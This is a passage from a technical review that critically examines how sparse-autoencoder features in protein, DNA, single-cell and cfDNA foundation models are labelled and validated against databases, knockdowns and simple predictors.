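These counts overstate the gap between features and neurons, because the SAE has 32 times as many features as the layer has neurons. The matches amount to 25% of the features and 14% of the neurons. Even the 25% may be too high, since the method counts feature-concept pairs and may count a feature twice if it matches two concepts. That could explain why Simon and Zou also report Swiss-Prot labels for fewer than 20% of features. The comparison also disadvantages neurons, because their activations can be negative and rescaling turned each neuron's lowest value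 into 0. A neuron that drops sharply at every binding site would therefore appear to be off there.

The number of concepts matched is better evidence for SAEs, although a larger dictionary also has more chances to match each concept. Other groups have used dictionaries of similar size. *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models*, an MIT article about *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025), gives an example in which the SAE expands 480 neurons into 20,000 nodes.

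### Matches that arise by chance

With 10,240 features, 433 concepts and five thresholds, each layer yields about 22 million scores. If researchers report only the best ones, some will be high by chance. If each score for an unrelated feature had a one-in-a-million chance of reaching an F1 of 0.5, about 22 out of 22 million independent scores would reach it.

Simon and Zou therefore split their proteins into two halves of 25,000. They picked matches on the first half and counted only those that also scored above 0.5 on the second. In the example, the 22 chance matches would each be tested once more, and almost certainly none would pass again.

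Held-out data doesn't help if proteins in one half have close relatives in the other. Proteins come in families with similar sequences, and a feature that responds to one large family will score well on both halves. Researchers may then mistake it for a feature that encodes a concept most of the family happens to share. This is a realistic concern because Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, found that protein models use family-specific features as well as generic ones. Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, reduced the problem in their sample by grouping proteins whose sequences were at least 30% identical and taking at most one from each group.

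As a control, Simon and Zou shuffled the weights of ESM-2 and repeated the procedure. The shuffled model produced hundreds of features that matched single amino acids but none that matched a Swiss-Prot concept. This result is much clearer than the one for English text, where random networks had label scores close to those of trained ones. Single amino acids, like single words, are easy to find even in a random network, but to recognise a binding site, the network has to learn to combine information from the surrounding sequence.

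### Labels that pass but don't fit

An F1 above 0.5 is a weak standard for assigning a label. Three features in one cluster all matched the barrel-shaped part of TonB-dependent receptors, a type of bacterial protein, with scores of 0.998, 0.793 and 0.611. The first is specific to these receptors, but the other two respond to similar barrels in many proteins. If the lowest-scoring feature had perfect recall, only 44% of its "on" positions would lie inside the structure named in its label. "Beta barrel", the general name for the shape, would be a better label.

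A feature with two unrelated meanings can also count as matched. Suppose it fires on every zinc finger and on every copy of an unrelated binding site, at the same number of positions for each. Precision is 0.5 and recall is 1 for both concepts, so the feature scores 0.67 on each, and the method records two good matches. A researcher can catch this by listing every concept the feature matches and checking whether they are related. With three meanings, the scores fall to 0.5 and the feature counts as unmatched. This case is harder to spot because the feature looks the same as one that encodes nothing known.

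### Features the database doesn't cover

When a feature fires where Swiss-Prot has no matching annotation, either the feature's label is wrong or the annotation is missing. Simon and Zou found examples of missing annotations. One feature fires on a single amino acid in a motif called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix annotation in Swiss-Prot, and a second database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for the remaining protein. Another feature indicated a domain that was missing from Swiss-Prot, and InterPro confirmed it. A third feature suggests where certain enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but those sites still need testing.

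Simon and Zou conclude that apparent false positives often indicate missing annotations. Their examples show that this happens, but not how often, because a few striking cases are easy to find among thousands of features. To measure the rate, someone would have to look up every false positive for a set of features.

Reference databases also have gaps. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short functional motifs in eukaryotes (organisms such as animals, plants and fungi) held only about 350 motifs in 2025. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025) expanded the search to more than 20 annotation sources and added a comparison of local protein structures in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*. Using more sources fills gaps but also gives each feature more chances to match something by luck.

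Simon and Zou used a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to describe features without a match. They gave it the database records of about 40 proteins that activated a feature to different degrees, along with the positions where the feature fired. Claude then used its description to predict how strongly the feature would fire on new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and real values was 0.72 across 1,200 features. Descriptions were almost as good for features that matched Swiss-Prot poorly as for those that matched it well.

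This test shows that a description can pick out the right proteins, but not that it identifies the right part of the protein, because Claude predicted only each feature's maximum activation across the whole chain. Claude also had the new proteins' database records, so the label "kinases" could score well for a feature that represents one step in a reaction if the records identify which proteins are kinases.

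### Labels based on shape

Setlur and colleagues tried to label features by the shape of the protein where they fire. They trained new SAEs on the same small ESM-2 model. For each amino acid, they took the 21-residue stretch around it and calculated 44 measurements, including how sharply the chain bends and twists, how many other parts it touches, and roughly which amino acids it contains. A classifier used these measurements to predict where a feature fires.

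They tested each classifier by shuffling the "on" positions within each protein 100 times and checking whether the real positions scored better. Because they tested thousands of features, they applied a correction that should keep false discoveries to about 5% of the features that pass. In layer 4, 93% of features passed.

But passing only means that shape predicts a feature's activity better than it does when positions are shuffled. Setlur and colleagues measured the strength of the prediction with PR-AUC, which summarises precision and recall over all cut-offs. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives about 0.01 because features are active at roughly 1% of positions. Of the layer 4 features that passed, 82% scored below 0.3 on new proteins, and only 6%, or about 575 features, scored above 0.6. In layers 2 and 6, fewer than 2% scored above 0.6.

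The shuffle test is also rather easy to pass. Many features fire on runs of neighbouring amino acids, and the shape of a chain changes gradually along its length. Shuffling breaks up those runs, so the real pattern can stand out from the shuffled versions just because it is continuous. Sliding the whole pattern along the protein would be a stricter comparison.

Shape does help when a database label is too broad to tell features apart. Four features in layer 4 all matched the same domain, "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase", but fired on different parts of it, and in 81% of cases they did not overlap on proteins they shared. The classifiers for all four scored above 0.65 and relied on different aspects of shape.

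Setlur and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these features. ESM-2 can predict which amino acids touch in the folded protein, so they ablated 200 features across 947 proteins and looked for changes in those predictions. They compared each feature with a control feature that fired about as rarely. For many features, ablation shifted the kind of contact expected from the label more than ablating the control did. This is better evidence than a general rise in error, because the label implies which property should change.

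For one feature, related to how far apart touching amino acids lie in the sequence, repeating the ablation at 11 strengths on 20 proteins showed that the effect grew steadily with strength. The direction of the effect on contacts at intermediate distances is unclear, because the paper's text reports that ablation made them less likely, while a figure caption describes an increase.

The shapes came from AlphaFold, a structure predictor that relies on patterns across related proteins. ESM-2 also learns from such patterns, so a feature could match an AlphaFold shape because both models picked up the same evolutionary pattern, even where the predicted shape is wrong. Setlur and colleagues acknowledged this circularity and checked a small set of proteins against structures from experiments.

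The classifiers were also applied to proteins known only from DNA in environmental samples, which often have no database annotations. In layer 6, 420 of the 10,240 features kept a median score above 0.5. Researchers can label those features by protein shape even where no database entry exists, although AlphaFold's predictions are less reliable for these proteins.

### Labels written by AI agents

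In May 2026, the research organisation Biohub released a much larger protein model called ESMC. *A world model of protein biology* (Biohub, 2026) describes the accompanying ESM Atlas, a map of 6.8 billion proteins organised by ESMC's representations of them. Users can explore the map through a dictionary of 16,384 SAE features from layer 60 of the 6-billion-parameter version of ESMC. The SAE keeps 64 features active at each amino acid.

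The size of the dictionary was a design choice that affects the labels. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* explains that a small dictionary may have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one may have separate features for zinc fingers, iron-sulphur clusters and calcium-binding loops. Biohub released versions with 8,192 to 131,072 features, so 16,384 is not the number of concepts in ESMC.

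AI agents wrote the labels by comparing features with known biology in protein databases. In *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC*, Hu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) identify the agents as GPT-5 and report that they described all 16,384 features. The largest categories are structural motifs (3,096 features) and binding sites for small molecules (2,984). Biohub's documentation for the features explains where the descriptions came from but includes no measure of their accuracy.

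The agents described every feature, which is a reason for caution. Swiss-Prot concepts matched fewer than 20% of features in the small ESM-2 model. ESMC is far larger and may represent more known biology. But the agents, like the model that labelled sound features, may have written descriptions even where none fits. If a feature encodes something unknown, the agents will probably give it the name of the nearest known concept.

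Checking such labels against the same databases is circular. Suppose a database wrongly lists 50 related proteins as zinc-binding. An agent sees that these proteins activate a feature and labels it "zinc-binding site". A second agent receives the label and 20 more proteins from the family, finds "zinc-binding" in their records and predicts that they will activate the feature. The prediction is correct, so the label gets a high score even though none of the proteins binds zinc. Using a different language model as the second agent wouldn't help, because the error is in the records.

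Hu and colleagues used the features to sort 974 microbial enzymes into 161 classes and got 78.9% right. BLASTp, a standard tool that looks for similar known sequences, got 80.5%, and a simple method based on three-letter fragments got 57.3%. For the 123 enzymes where BLASTp found no match, the correct class was among the top five feature-based predictions 62.1% of the time. These results show that the features carry information about what enzymes do, but they could easily be mistaken for evidence that the features' labels are correct.

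But the classifier used only the features' activity, so it would have scored the same if every label had been wrong. Hu and colleagues assume the labels are correct and note that they make biochemical sense. For example, the feature most informative about hydrolases, enzymes that use water to split molecules, has a label describing the active site of a well-known group of hydrolases. This match is weak evidence for the label, because the agents wrote the labels from databases that already identify many of these proteins as hydrolases. Knowing the feature's activity alone also removes at most about 5% of the uncertainty over whether an enzyme in this collection is a hydrolase (its mutual information with enzyme class is 0.025).

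Proteins of unknown function would provide a fairer test. In Benchling's *Behind the Model*, Sal Candido, first author of Biohub's ESMC preprint, says that agents can often make good guesses about such proteins from the descriptions of their active features. He adds that the preprint doesn't go into this. Researchers could remove the circularity by recording the guesses now and scoring them as laboratories work out what the proteins do.

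### A virus feature in a DNA model

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, by Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, describes a model trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA to predict the next letter. The interpretability company Goodfire worked with the team to train SAEs on the model. Even experts struggle to read DNA directly, as Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2* points out. To label features, the researchers searched for ones that fired more often on DNA containing a chosen concept than on other DNA.

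One feature, number 19746, fires on prophages, which are viruses that have infected bacteria and inserted their DNA into the bacterial genome. It also fires on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria store between copies of a repeated sequence as a record of past infections. The spacers gave the researchers a way to test what the feature encodes.

The feature still fired on spacers with scrambled letters, although scrambling should have switched it off if Evo 2 had memorised viral sequences. It also fired on the DNA after the last repeat, where the model might predict another spacer. Brixi and colleagues conclude that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses instead of recognising particular viral sequences.

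The test rules out simple memorisation as the reason the feature fires on spacers, but other explanations remain:

| What the feature might encode | Prophages | Real spacers | Scrambled spacers | DNA after the last repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised viral sequences | Fires | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Viral origin, inferred from context | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Two unrelated patterns, prophages and CRISPR arrays | Fires | Fires | Fires | Fires |
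| DNA that looks out of place | Fires | Fires | Fires | Unclear |
| **Observed** | **Fires** | **Fires** | **Fires** | **Fires** |

Placing the same scrambled DNA outside a CRISPR array would test the last explanation, because DNA that looks out of place should still activate the feature there. The second and third explanations are harder to tell apart because both fit every result so far. If the third is correct, the feature has two meanings.

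*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) tested the same feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it fired cleanly on the prophages, while in others it was noisy or fired elsewhere. After smoothing and filtering, its signal scored 0.636 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best existing tool scored about 0.79. A score of 0.636 is impressive for a single feature that nobody trained to find prophages, but "prophage" is clearly not a complete description of when it fires.

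They also did the kind of count needed to test InterPLM's claim about missing annotations. Several DNA models flagged 305 regions outside the known prophages, and the researchers reviewed all of them by hand. They judged 22 to be likely prophages and another 92 possible ones. Most of the rest showed only weak signs of a virus or belonged to other kinds of mobile DNA, which moves between genomes and can resemble a prophage. Some false positives are therefore missing annotations, but only 7% of these regions were likely prophages. The regions came from classifiers, not from feature 19746 alone, though Brixi and colleagues also saw that feature activate on unannotated DNA containing genes typical of prophages.

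Brixi and colleagues also introduced mutations into thousands of human genes and found another Evo 2 feature that fires mainly after the most damaging kinds, such as those that shift how a cell reads all the following letters. As with synthetic time series, they knew exactly what had changed in each input. Features for the coding and non-coding parts of human genes also worked on the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in the training data. This was a fairly mild test because mammoth genes closely resemble those of living elephants.

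### Steering and laboratory tests

Simon and Zou used steering to distinguish between two possible labels for a feature. Collagen-like proteins have a glycine at every third position, so a feature that fires on those glycines could encode either "glycine" or "glycine repeated every three positions". They took a short sequence with one glycine and a hidden amino acid three places later, then strengthened features only at the visible glycine. Strengthening three features with the repeating pattern also raised the predicted probability of glycine at the hidden position, while strengthening three ordinary glycine features changed the prediction only at the visible glycine.

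This is a strong test because the two labels predict different results. Simon and Zou also didn't change the part of the activations that the SAE couldn't reconstruct, so reconstruction error can't explain the effect, as it might in the Chronos study. But the test covers three features out of thousands, and they chose this pattern because it is simple to measure. Most biological concepts have no such obvious signature in the sequence.

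Researchers can measure more when a model predicts structure. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports steering structural properties in a larger ESM-2 model, which the structure predictor ESMFold is built on. Goodfire reported only early signs that steering Evo 2 could control protein structure, and found it considerably more complex than steering a language model.

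Both large projects ran laboratory experiments, but neither used them to test feature labels. Biohub tested proteins that its structure predictor had helped design to bind five medical targets. The *Nature* version of the Evo 2 study, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), reports experiments on designed DNA that controls which parts of a genome are accessible to the cell. Other predictive models guided those designs. Success in either case shows that the models are useful, but not that their features are labeled correctly.

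Laboratory measurements can still help with labelling. Adams and colleagues used linear probes to connect features to heat stability and to a protein's location in the cell, and looked for parts of the sequence already known to affect these properties. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* describes a similar approach for small antibodies. Features associated with high melting temperatures marked known stabilising parts, along with amino acids that nobody had linked to stability before. Experts still had to interpret each feature by hand. A laboratory could test the newly identified amino acids by replacing them and measuring whether the antibody unfolds at a lower temperature.

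## Single-cell features tested against gene knockdowns

Databases record what biologists already know. To test whether a model has learned how genes affect one another, researchers can also switch off a gene in living cells, measure what changes, and compare the result with the model's features.

Almost all cells in a body have the same genes, but a neuron and a liver cell use different ones. To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA. Single-cell sequencing counts the RNA copies of each gene in one cell at a time, and biologists call this count the gene's expression. The result for one cell can be a list of 2,000 active genes with a count for each. An expert may recognise some of the names, but can't tell from the list which genes control which others.

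### Genes that rise together

Geneformer and scGPT are foundation models trained on tens of millions of such lists. According to the review *Single-Cell Whole-Transcriptome Detection Expands the Observable RNA Space for AI Virtual-Cell Models*, Geneformer receives the names of a cell's genes, ranked by expression with an adjustment for how common each gene is across all cells, and learns to fill in hidden names. scGPT receives gene names and expression values, and learns to fill in hidden values.

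To do this well, a model has to learn which genes tend to be active together (co-expression), but not necessarily why. Genes are often co-expressed because the same transcription factor, a protein that turns genes up or down, controls them all.

Suppose a transcription factor R keeps gene A at twice R's level and gene B at three times R's level. When R is at 5, A is at 10 and B is at 15. In every ordinary cell, B is 1.5 times A, so a model can fill in B perfectly from A without representing R. If an experimenter forces A down to 2, B stays at 15 because R hasn't changed, but a model using the 1.5 ratio predicts 3.

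CRISPR interference (CRISPRi) lets biologists knock down a chosen gene. A guide molecule leads a protein to the gene, where it blocks the cell from copying the gene into RNA. *Mapping information-rich genotype-phenotype landscapes with genome-scale Perturb-seq* (Replogle, Saunders and colleagues, 2022) describes knocking down genes across the genome in K562, a line of human leukaemia cells, and then sequencing the cells' RNA. The resulting changes in gene activity don't depend on what people can perceive or on what a database lists.

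### An atlas of 107,000 features

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained TopK SAEs on every layer of both models and found 82,525 active features in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT. Kendiukhov describes the Geneformer features as at least 82,525 biological concepts. However, as with ESMC, the dictionary size was a design choice, and the total combines features from 18 layers, which may represent some of the same concepts along different directions.

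To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it fired most strongly and checked whether they overlapped with known gene sets in five databases more than chance would explain. If a set contains 200 of 10,000 genes, 20 random genes would include 0.4 genes from the set on average, and the chance of including six or more is about two in a million. After correcting for the number of tests, 52.4% of Geneformer's features and 31.0% of scGPT's matched at least one set. One feature in Geneformer's first layer fires on CDK1, CDC20 and other genes that are active when cells divide.

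This is a looser standard than the F1 scores used for protein features, because a feature can match a set while firing on only a few of its genes. Kendiukhov also does not report how many matches an untrained model produces, so it is unclear how many of the matches depend on what Geneformer learned.

### Ablating features with known labels

Kendiukhov next tested whether Geneformer uses its features, by ablating 50 well-annotated ones in layer 11 across 200 cells each. The specificity of a feature is

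$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|\bar\Delta_{\text{target}}|}{|\bar\Delta_{\text{other}}|}$$

where $\bar\Delta_{\text{target}}$ is the average change in the model's output scores at genes that belong to the feature's label, and $\bar\Delta_{\text{other}}$ is the average change at all other genes. The median was 2.36, and 30 of the 50 features scored above 2. The highest score was 114.5, for a feature labelled as restraining cell differentiation.

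The very high specificity scores are less impressive than they look, because rises and falls at the other genes cancel out in the average. If half of those genes rise by 0.3 and half fall by 0.3, $\bar\Delta_{\text{other}}$ is zero and the specificity is infinite. For the top feature, the average change was −0.208 at its own genes and only 0.002 at the other genes.

The test is also biased towards confirming a feature's label. Ablating a feature directly changes activations only at the genes where it fires, and its label comes from the genes where it fires most, so those genes should usually change more than the rest. The result is still evidence that later layers use these features.

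For scGPT, the median specificity was 0.98, and no feature scored above 2. Kendiukhov had not saved the cells' expression values and instead gave the model a value of 1.0 for every gene. Those inputs do not resemble real cells, so the result is weak evidence about scGPT either way.

### The knockdown test

For the main test, Kendiukhov ran Geneformer on cells in which Replogle and colleagues had knocked down one of 100 genes, using 20 cells per gene. A feature counted as responding if its activation differed clearly and significantly from that in untreated cells. For the 48 genes that were transcription factors with known targets in the TRRUST database, Kendiukhov checked whether the responding features fired on those targets.

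| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Knockdowns that changed at least one feature | 92 of 100 |
| Responding features per knockdown | 2.54 |
| Transcription factors with a feature matching their targets | 3 of 48 |
| Matching features per knockdown | 0.03 |

The last figure is an average over all 100 knockdowns, although only 48 could produce a match. Counting only those 48 gives about 0.06, which is still very low. The three matches were MAX, PHB2 and SRF, and they may be due to chance. With an uncorrected 5% cutoff, one test for each of the 48 transcription factors would produce 2.4 matches by chance on average. Kendiukhov reports no control that pairs each factor's responding features with the targets of a different factor.

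Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer's features encode co-expression and pathway membership but hardly any regulation. In the example of R, A and B, a feature that fires on both A and B will match a database that lists them in the same pathway. Ablating it will hurt the model's predictions for both genes, because the model uses each to predict the other. But the feature doesn't encode the direction of regulation, so it can't show that lowering R changes A and B while lowering A doesn't change B.

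But the knockdown test can't show whether a feature encodes direction. Geneformer received the cells after the knockdown, so it didn't have to predict the effects. If knocking down R lowers A and B, a feature that only groups A and B can respond to the change and pass. A feature that does encode regulation can fail if the targets listed in TRRUST barely change in leukaemia cells, or if 20 cells are too few to detect the change. Kendiukhov also acknowledges that TRRUST covers only a fraction of real targets. Comparing the features with the genes that changed in the experiment would have avoided relying on TRRUST.

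Kendiukhov checked whether the SAEs had been trained on too few kinds of cells. New SAEs trained on a mixture of leukaemia, immune, kidney and lung cells produced matches for five transcription factors instead of three, but none of the original three was among them. Kendiukhov takes this as evidence that the limitation lies in the model rather than the SAE. The result does make a shortage of cell types a less likely explanation, but the dictionary size, knockdown cells and target lists were unchanged, so they could still be limiting the matches.

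### Predicting which genes change

A companion study, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026), provides stronger evidence. It tested whether Geneformer's attention weights, which control how much the model draws on one gene when processing another, predict which genes change after a knockdown. Researchers had treated these weights as showing which genes regulate which. The study checked the predictions against the measured changes instead of TRRUST.

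The attention weights reached an AUC of 0.70, the same as simple correlations between genes. Ranking genes by how much their expression varies from cell to cell reached 0.88. That ranking is the same whichever gene the experimenter knocks down, so it contains no information about which genes regulate which. It works because some genes change easily in response to almost anything. Adding attention weights to these simple statistics did not improve the predictions.

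In a line of retinal cells, attention scored higher than correlation (0.75 versus 0.66), but variance still scored higher than both, at 0.87. Attention is only one part of what the model computes, so regulation could be encoded elsewhere. A third study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026), ablated SAE features and traced the effects on later features. The direction of the effects on genes matched knockdown data 56.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

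### Features that match nothing

Depending on the layer, 41% to 55% of Geneformer's features match no known gene set. These could be noise, or they could encode biology that no database covers. Kendiukhov grouped features that often fire together into modules. In the four layers examined, 95% to 98.5% of the unmatched features shared a module with matched ones.

This sounds like evidence that the unmatched features are meaningful, but Kendiukhov gives three reasons for caution:

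- Each layer has only 6 to 12 modules, which together contain 96% to 99.5% of all features, so nearly any feature will share a module with matched ones.
- Features may fire together because of shared statistical properties, such as how often they fire, and not because of shared biology.
- Nobody tested the unmatched features with knockdowns.

The first problem makes the percentage almost uninformative, because 99.3% of all features in layer 11 belong to a module, compared with 98.5% of unmatched ones. Kendiukhov concludes only that most unmatched features are not random noise.

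Unmatched features may still reflect biology that is already known. Only 2–3% of them formed clusters with similar top genes, and some of those clusters consisted of genes for ribosomes, the well-studied structures that make a cell's proteins.

### Networks with known wiring

No one has a complete list of which genes regulate which in a real cell. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, therefore made artificial cells with 128 genes, each regulated by ten others. A cell's state $x$, which determines the expression of every gene, changes over time according to

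$$dx = (A x + b + \gamma)\,dt + \sigma\,dw$$

The matrix $A$ contains the strength and sign of every regulatory link, $b$ is a baseline, $\gamma$ is zero except at the gene that the experimenter perturbs, and the last term is random noise. The direct effect of a perturbation is $A\gamma$. The average cell stops changing when $Ax + b + \gamma = 0$, so the total effect, including knock-on effects, is to shift the average state by $-A^{-1}\gamma$. Researchers can therefore compare a model with these exact effects.

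Rezaei Jafari and colleagues trained a version of scGPT from scratch on eight million unperturbed artificial cells, then added a second network and trained the combined model to predict the effects of perturbations. They used attribution rather than SAEs, tracing each prediction back through the model to calculate how much each input contributed. They did this for both the expression of the perturbed gene and the separate input that specifies which gene to perturb.

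One of the two main kinds of control was a set of models with random weights, either throughout or only in the added network. After five rounds of training, the trained model already matched the true links better than the random models did in its attributions to the perturbation input, but not yet in its predictions. Learning could therefore be detected inside the model before it appeared in the output.

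The second control was a set of networks with rewired links, in which every gene kept the same number of incoming and outgoing links. If the attributions fit these false networks as well as the real one, they don't show which genes regulate which. When the researchers used the complete list of true links, attributions to the perturbed gene's expression matched direct targets modestly better in the real network than in the rewired ones. The attributions did not show whether a link raises or lowers its target's expression.

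To imitate biologists' partial knowledge, the researchers then looked at only the six genes that changed most after each perturbation and revealed which of these were direct targets. The attributions easily beat randomly chosen targets and shuffled perturbations, which many researchers would accept as proof that the model had learned regulation. But none did significantly better on the true network than on the rewired ones. The attributions had identified genes that change a lot without distinguishing direct targets from the rest.

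Real databases like TRRUST are also incomplete, so a good score against them could be misleading in the same way. But the artificial cells are much simpler than real ones, and the study tested only one perturbation model.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, draw a broader lesson from the single-cell results. They argue that interpretability is about the model, not the world. Some researchers hope to make scientific discoveries by reading the features of accurate models, but they argue that this can't work if the model never learned the mechanism behind its data, and that training a model to predict does little to make it learn that mechanism. They propose building models around reusable mechanisms from the start.

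In their starkest example, from *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems to predict where each planet would be next. Its predictions on new systems had an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its star is proportional to $m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses and $r$ is the distance between them. If the model had learned this law, it should have needed only a little further training to output forces. Vafa and colleagues trained it on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly.

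They also trained it on force strengths from 10,000 systems and used software to search for a formula that fit its predictions. For five samples of systems, the software found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

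This shows that the model didn't readily apply Newton's law to a new task, but it doesn't show what the model computed instead. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, studied that question with their own, simpler orbit models. They used linear probes to look for information about the gravitational force and the shape of the orbit. Kepler had described orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

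| Past positions the model could use | Probe $R^2$ for force | Probe $R^2$ for ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that models with a long history fit an ellipse and continue the curve, while models with a short history calculate forces. The ellipse models also made better long-range predictions. A model can therefore fail a test for Newton's law while still representing a true regularity. The evidence is not conclusive, because the models may not use what the probes found, and both quantities were fairly easy to read in both models. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) similarly found that improving a model's readout of a physical quantity doesn't necessarily make its long forecasts more reliable.

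Posner and colleagues are right that a feature is not evidence about the world on its own. But an overseer often needs to know exactly what a model computes, whether or not the result matches the world. Engineers who know that their orbit model fits ellipses can expect it to fail when the spacecraft they are tracking fires its engine, even if every forecast so far has been perfect. Similarly, the finding that Geneformer's features mostly group co-expressed genes matters to a team that uses the model to choose drug targets. In the earlier example, the team should not rely on it to show that a drug has to act on R and not on A.

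The two aims also require different tests of a label. Suppose a model groups 30 genes as targets of SRF because they rose together in its training data, but a knockdown shows that SRF controls only five of them. A biologist should reject the label "targets of SRF" because it describes the cell incorrectly. An overseer who wants to predict the model's mistakes needs to know that the model treats all 30 genes as targets. A knockdown can't show this, so the overseer has to test the model itself, for example by lowering SRF in the input and checking whether its predicted levels of all 30 genes fall.

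## Alzheimer's blood-test features turned into a simple predictor

Another way to test a feature's label is to measure what it describes without using the model. If a disease model's most important features encode something measurable, researchers can check how well that measurement alone predicts the disease. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, a January 2026 study with the neuroscience company Prima Mente, tries this with Pleiades, a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood.

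### What the model reads

Dying cells release DNA into the blood in short pieces. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, which protect it from the enzymes that cut it. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains that about 147 base pairs (letters of DNA) wrap around each spool and another protein protects about 20 more, so fragments are most often about 167 base pairs long. Fragment lengths therefore give clues about which cells died and how. Methylation, a chemical mark that helps control which genes a cell uses, is another clue.

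A blood sample contains millions of fragments, and any difference between patients and healthy people is in the proportions of different kinds of fragments. So a person would learn very little from looking at the individual fragments that most strongly activate a feature.

The largest version of Pleiades has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 1.9 trillion tokens, each representing either one DNA letter or a methyl group. To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente's researchers selected DNA fragments from regions of the genome where methylation differs between relevant cell types. A second network combined the model's activations for these fragments into a summary of each region, then used the summaries to make a prediction for each person. This network was trained on data from 81 people at Oxford, about half of whom had Alzheimer's, with patients and controls matched for age and sex.

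### Nine features that track length

Goodfire first trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades. The probes accurately recovered a fragment's methylation and length, but were less accurate about where in the genome it came from. The disease classifier therefore had access to both methylation and length, but the probes couldn't show which it used.

To find out, the researchers trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradient attribution, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a prediction. In its common form, the contribution of feature $i$ is

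$$a_i = f_i\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial f_i}$$

where $f_i$ is the feature's strength and $y$ is the model's score for Alzheimer's. If a feature has strength 3 and each extra unit raises the score by 0.2, its attribution is 0.6. This approximates what ablation would show, but it can fail when the score levels off. If strengthening the feature beyond 2 makes no difference, its attribution at 3 is zero, even though removing it would lower the score.

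Nine features accounted for most of the classification performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. This surprised the researchers, who had expected methylation to matter most because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

A feature that correlates strongly with fragment length may encode something else, such as the number of tokens. If each methyl group adds a token, a 167-letter fragment with six methyl groups has as many tokens as an unmethylated fragment of 173 letters. A feature that counts tokens should respond equally to both, but a feature for length should not. Running such matched pairs through Pleiades would take little compute, but Goodfire reports no such test. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's detection*, a page for potential customers, mentions ablating the main signals to reveal weaker ones but gives no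 results.

The researchers also examined how the model's activations change with fragment length. The activations form a U-shaped curve when reduced to three dimensions, and the researchers measured how sharply it bends at each length. They argue that the model treats biologically important lengths differently, but their account is inconsistent. They report a minimum in curvature around 167 base pairs in the results section, but describe peaks at 147 and 167 in the discussion. Fragments near 167 base pairs are also by far the most common, so an unusual shape there could reflect their frequency in the data.

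### Rebuilding the prediction

The researchers next tried to predict Alzheimer's from fragment lengths without using Pleiades' activations. They calculated seven measures in each of 354 regions, such as the median length and the share of fragments too short to wrap fully around a nucleosome, which gave 2,478 candidates. In each of 100 rounds, they drew a random sample from the 81 people and selected the most useful candidates. They kept the 11 selected in at least 90 rounds.

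The final predictor was a logistic regression, which multiplies each measure $r_j$ by a weight $b_j$, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 r_1 + \cdots + b_{11} r_{11})}}$$

A reader can inspect all 11 measures and their weights, which is impossible with 7 billion parameters. Sequencing software can measure fragment length without anyone recognising a pattern.

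The rebuilt predictor tests whether "fragment length", the label given to the nine features, is useful for predicting the disease. If the label described the features poorly, measuring length directly might not predict the disease. But a failure would have been hard to interpret, because the formula could be too simple even if the label were correct.

Success is also ambiguous because the test compares the predictor with patients' diagnoses, not with the model. A predictor based on p-tau217, a blood protein that is already a leading marker of Alzheimer's, would probably do well on the same people. But this would reveal nothing about Pleiades's features, because Pleiades never receives protein measurements. The single-cell studies showed the same gap between explaining the model and explaining the world.

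Goodfire reports only how well the rebuilt predictor matches diagnoses. Comparing its predictions with those of Pleiades person by person would be more informative, because two predictors can each classify 20 of 25 people correctly and still disagree about ten of them. If the rebuilt predictor made the same mistakes as Pleiades, that would be better evidence that both rely on the same information.

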